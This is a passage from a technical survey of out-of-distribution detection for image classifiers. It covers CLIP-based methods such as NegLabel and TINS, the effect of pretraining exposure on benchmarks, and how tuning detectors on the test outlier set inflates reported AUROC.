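The mixing share $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With 100 fully collapsed classes, the angle between two class averages, measured from the centre, has a cosine of −1/99, so an even mixture lies at about 70% of the usual distance from the centre. Wang and colleagues attach a small extra output to the network and train it to detect such shorter distances, while another part of the loss pushes the mixtures away from the directions of the known classes. They drop the extra output after training and use an ordinary score such as MSP on the reshaped features.

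The BootOOD paper reports that its method beats post-hoc detectors and other training methods that use no outliers on CIFAR-100, and that it is competitive with outlier exposure. The method assumes that close outliers lie between known classes. That may suit an LSUN bedroom with a bed, a lamp and a wardrobe, because the image shares features with all three classes. It suits a church tower less well, because the network may place the tower among the skyscrapers rather than between skyscrapers and another class.

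### Models with earlier training on other images

A large pretrained model improves results on close outliers much more. The fine-tuned vision transformer that Ren and colleagues tested in 2021 reached 94.42% on CIFAR-10 outliers. No ResNet-18 detector in the table comes close to that, though the table's averages for close outliers also include Tiny ImageNet.

CLIP can work without any such fine-tuning. It turns an image into one list of numbers and a phrase such as "a photo of a wolf" into another, and the two lists are similar when the phrase fits the image. MCM compares the image only with the known class names. NegLabel adds negative labels, which are words from WordNet that are far in meaning from the known classes. Let $v$ be the image's features, $t_1, \dots, t_C$ those of the known names and $n_1, \dots, n_L$ those of the negative labels. The score is

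$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{v\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{v\cdot t_i/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{L} e^{v\cdot n_j/\tau}}$$

With the usual temperature $\tau$ of 0.01, small differences in similarity change the score a lot. If we ignore all other words, an image with a similarity of 0.28 to its closest known class name and 0.26 to its closest negative label scores $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88, so the detector would probably accept it.

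#### How TINS learns from the test images

NegLabel uses a list of words fixed before testing, which may include none that fits the outliers in the test set, whereas TINS generates new words as the test images arrive.

1. It scores each image against the known names, the fixed negative labels and any labels it has learned so far.
2. If the score is below 0.3, TINS treats the image as a possible outlier. It takes the phrase "a photo of", adds an artificial word and adjusts the numbers for that word in 30 small steps until the phrase fits the image.
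3. It discards the new label if the label fits the average image of any known class better than that class's own name does. The averages come from 16 training images per class.
4. It stores up to 2,000 learned labels and scores the image again.

The adjustment in step 2 minimises

$$1-\cos(t,v) + \frac{\lambda}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\bigl(1+\cos(t,\mu_c)\bigr)$$

where $t$ is the new phrase, $\mu_c$ is the average image of class $c$, and $\lambda$ is 0.3. The first part pulls the phrase towards the image, and the sum pushes it away from the known classes.

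In the example above, the image scored 0.88, so TINS would learn nothing from it. But TINS may already have learned a label from an earlier image of the same kind that scored below 0.3. If that label has a similarity of 0.31 to the current image, the current image's score drops to about 0.05, and the detector rejects it. TINS can therefore catch outliers that it would miss using only the fixed words, provided some similar images have already scored low.

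The same process can go wrong if a difficult known image scores below 0.3, since TINS may then learn a label that describes a known class. Yang and colleagues tested TINS without its safeguards, using ImageNet as the known classes. The average FPR95 was 44.32%, worse than the 25.40% for NegLabel, which does no such learning. The full method reached 6.72%. Much of the improvement came from shuffling the negative labels into equal groups and averaging the scores from each group, which stops the growing number of labels from lowering every image's score.

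#### The CIFAR-100 results

With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, TINS lowers near-OOD FPR95 from InterNeg's 62.54% to 33.44%, and far-OOD FPR95 from 20.02% to 2.90%. Near-OOD AUROC improves by only 2.9 points, because FPR95 is much more sensitive to images near the threshold.

The results for each outlier set are more informative than the averages.

| Outlier set | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (near) | 82.25% | 51.32% |
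| Tiny ImageNet (near) | 94.47% | 15.57% |
| Textures (far) | 98.90% | 3.14% |
| Places365 (far) | 97.30% | 8.47% |
| Handwritten digits, house numbers (far) | 100.00% | 0.00% |

The improvement on scenes is large. None of the detectors that Lee and Kang ran on a ResNet-18 exceeded 81% on Places365, while TINS is close to the limit of about 98% that leftover overlap with CIFAR-100 may impose on that set. This leaves little room to improve on the benchmark. On CIFAR-10, however, TINS is only half a point above plain MSP on a Wide ResNet trained from scratch, and about 12 points below the fine-tuned transformer of 2021.

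Image quality may be part of the reason. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 pictures have the same size and source, and both become blurry when enlarged for CLIP. Tiny ImageNet and Places365 pictures start out larger. If they are sharper when CLIP receives them, a learned label could describe the sharpness as well as the subject. Yang and colleagues did not test this, but shrinking every outlier set to 32 by 32 pixels in the same way before enlarging it would show how much sharpness matters.

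#### When the stream of images changes

A standard test is easier for a method that learns during testing, because all the outliers in a run come from the same dataset. Yang and colleagues tried harder conditions, with ImageNet as the known classes. In one test, they ran TINS on four outlier sets in sequence without resetting what it had learned. FPR95 on textures was 10.09% when they came first and 22.84% when they came last, after one set of plants and animals and two of scenes. Labels learned from the earlier sets evidently suited textures less well, but the result was still much better than NegLabel's 43.56%.

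The share of outliers also affects how well TINS works. With scenes from the SUN dataset as outliers, its FPR95 was 2.47% when known images and outliers were equally common and 12.22% when there were 50 known images for every outlier. When outliers are rare, TINS has fewer examples to learn from and more chances to learn from known images by mistake.

### Whether the model already knows the "unknown" classes

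In these tests, an unknown class is one missing from the list of 100 names, but the model may have seen it in training. CLIP was trained on a huge collection of web images and their text, which must have included dogs, ships, kitchens and bedrooms. Negative labels work only because CLIP learned to match such words to images, so NegLabel and TINS depend on that training.

The results suggest that seeing the outlier classes in pretraining is not enough on its own to reject near outliers. MCM uses CLIP and the 100 known class names, and its near AUROC of 71.00% is about 9 points below that of MSP on a small network trained only on CIFAR-100. CLIP has surely seen many dogs, but if "dog" isn't on the list of names, "wolf" may still be the best match. NegLabel adds thousands of words and gains 13.7 points on the far sets but nothing on the near ones. It picks words that are far from the known classes,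 and "dog" may be too close to "wolf" to qualify. Only the methods that also learn from the test images get better at rejecting near outliers.

Whether exposure makes the test unfair depends on what the result is meant to show. If the goal is to sort photographs into 100 categories and set the rest aside, there is no reason to avoid a model that recognises the rest. For that purpose, the 97.30% on Places365 is a real improvement, and results on LSUN should improve similarly because its category names are ordinary English words.

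But the figure is weak evidence about performance on objects that appeared after CLIP's training or that rarely occur on the web, such as a new machine part or an unusual medical scan. Li and colleagues saw AUROC jump when pretraining had included the source of the outliers, which suggests that results on common objects are too optimistic for rare ones. A cleaner test would remove every picture of certain classes before pretraining, as Lang and colleagues effectively did on a smaller scale with their bird and insect networks.

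### Testing on an outlier set that the detector has never seen

Many detectors use some outliers before the test, even if only to set a constant. Researchers usually guard against overfitting by testing on different images from the same outlier dataset. Lee and Kang point out that this check misses a detector that has learned to recognise the dataset. Such a detector will do well on new images from that dataset and may do badly on everything else.

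They measured the difference with two protocols, using six outlier sets for CIFAR-100. They split the known test images and each outlier set into halves. In the usual protocol, they fitted a detector to one half of the known images and one half of the target outlier set, then tested it on the other halves. In the hold-out protocol, they fitted it to the same known images and halves of the five other outlier sets, and tested it on exactly the same images as before. If $w(t)$ and $h(t)$ are the AUROCs on target set $t$ under the usual and hold-out protocols, the inflation is the average difference over all the sets in $T$:

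$$I = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\bigl(w(t)-h(t)\bigr)$$

They repeated this for detectors that vary widely in flexibility. The AUROCs below are averages over six kinds of network, each trained three times.

| What Lee and Kang fitted | Usual protocol | Held out | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 80.84% | 80.84% | 0.00 |
| One constant, on a designated validation set | 80.74% | 80.73% | 0.01 |
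| One constant, on the target set | 82.28% | 80.75% | 1.53 |
| A linear combination of 13 measurements | 85.23% | 80.42% | 4.80 |
| A small network using the same 13 | 87.62% | 79.77% | 7.85 |
| A linear combination of all the features | 94.51% | 74.70% | 19.82 |
| A small network using all the features | 94.21% | 74.54% | 19.67 |

When the target dataset is held out, every fitted detector in the table does worse than VarRatio, some slightly and some badly. The linear fit to all the features is almost 14 points better than VarRatio under the usual protocol, but 6 points worse on an outlier set that was not used to fit it. Its FPR95, here the share of outliers accepted, rises from 26.20% under the usual protocol to 79.84% on the held-out set, compared with 72.72% for VarRatio.

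Choosing one constant on a designated validation set neither helps nor hurts on average. OpenOOD designates Tiny ImageNet as the validation set for CIFAR-100, but it is also one of the six test sets, so this row is not a perfect hold-out. For individual network types, the difference between the protocols ranged from −1.19 to 0.52 points.

#### Why the gain disappears

Lee and Kang tested on ImageNet whether the inflation comes from ordinary overfitting by a model with too many parameters. They gave the same 13 measurements to increasingly large networks. Going from 13 parameters to about 540,000 raised the inflation only from 1.94 to 3.55 points, and the held-out AUROC barely changed.

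The detector's inputs matter more. None of the 13 measurements, such as the smallest distance to a class average or the gap between the two top logits, identifies which class an image is near. To isolate the effect of class identity, Lee and Kang gave a linear detector the overall size of an image's features and its distances to all 100 CIFAR-100 classes, either in a fixed class order or sorted from smallest to largest. Both versions contain the same numbers, but sorting removes the information about which distance belongs to which class.

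| Distances | Usual protocol | Held out | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by size | 86.85% | 80.02% | 6.83 |
| In class order | 92.95% | 76.12% | 16.83 |

A detector's gain on one kind of outlier may not carry over to others. For example, Kim and colleagues trained a classifier that tended to mistake textures for forests. A detector fitted on textures could learn to reject anything close to "forest", which would work very well on more textures. But it would not help reject handwritten digits, and it would wrongly reject real forests.

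Lee and Kang also derive the size of the effect for a linear detector. Let $\Delta_t$ be the arrow from the average known image to the average image in outlier set $t$, measured in units of the normal variation within each group. Let $\theta_t$ be the angle between that arrow and the average arrow for the other outlier sets. The loss of separation from holding out set $t$ is

$$\lVert \Delta_t \rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

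If all the outlier sets lie in the same direction, the cosine is 1 and a detector fitted to some of them loses no AUROC on the others. On CIFAR-100, the average cosine was 0.73 for sorted distances and 0.32 for distances in class order. For an outlier set two units away, a detector fitted to that set has an AUROC of about 92%. A detector fitted to the other sets would have an AUROC of about 85% with a cosine of 0.73 and 67% with a cosine of 0.32. On ImageNet, the formula's predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured losses.

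Fitting on a wider range of outliers helps, but not enough to beat VarRatio. With distances in class order, the held-out AUROC rose from 67.02% after fitting on one outlier set to 76.12% with five. It was still rising, so a larger and more varied collection might eventually beat VarRatio. Lee and Kang tried only linear detectors and small networks on two benchmarks, and other ways of fitting could lose less accuracy on new test sets.

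### Older LSUN results tuned on LSUN

Lee and Kang's benchmark takes its scenes from Places365 rather than LSUN, so their study can only suggest how far older LSUN results are inflated. When they held out Places365, a linear fit to 13 measurements derived from the class-order distances lost 18.85 points, while the sorted version lost 5.41.

ODIN has a relatively mild version of this problem. It has two tuned settings, so it is similar to the detector with one constant tuned on the target set, which lost 1.53 points on average and 3.66 for the worst type of network. Tuning of this kind therefore probably explains a small part of ODIN's 20.9-point lead over MSP on shrunken LSUN photographs. However, the false detail in those photographs could make the tuning unusually effective, because it provides a strong signal to tune on.

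The Mahalanobis detector behind the 98.2% figure has more freedom to adapt because it learns a weight for each network layer. Lee and Kang note that it learns a new set of weights for each outlier dataset. The layer distances don't show which class an image is near, so the closest comparison is the linear fit to 13 measurements, which lost 4.8 points. Even twice that loss would explain only a small part of the 46.4-point fall on LSUN-FIX. Aliasing and the smaller set of known classes remain important possible causes.

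Holding out only LSUN-resize would not show whether a detector's gain carries over to new test sets. The pixel mixture of Ahmed and Courville did almost equally well on LSUN-resize, iSUN and resized Tiny ImageNet, which suggests that all three sets have the same kind of damage. A detector fitted on iSUN could learn to recognise that damage and then appear to generalise to LSUN-resize. Fitting on the damaged sets and testing on LSUN-FIX would remove this advantage.
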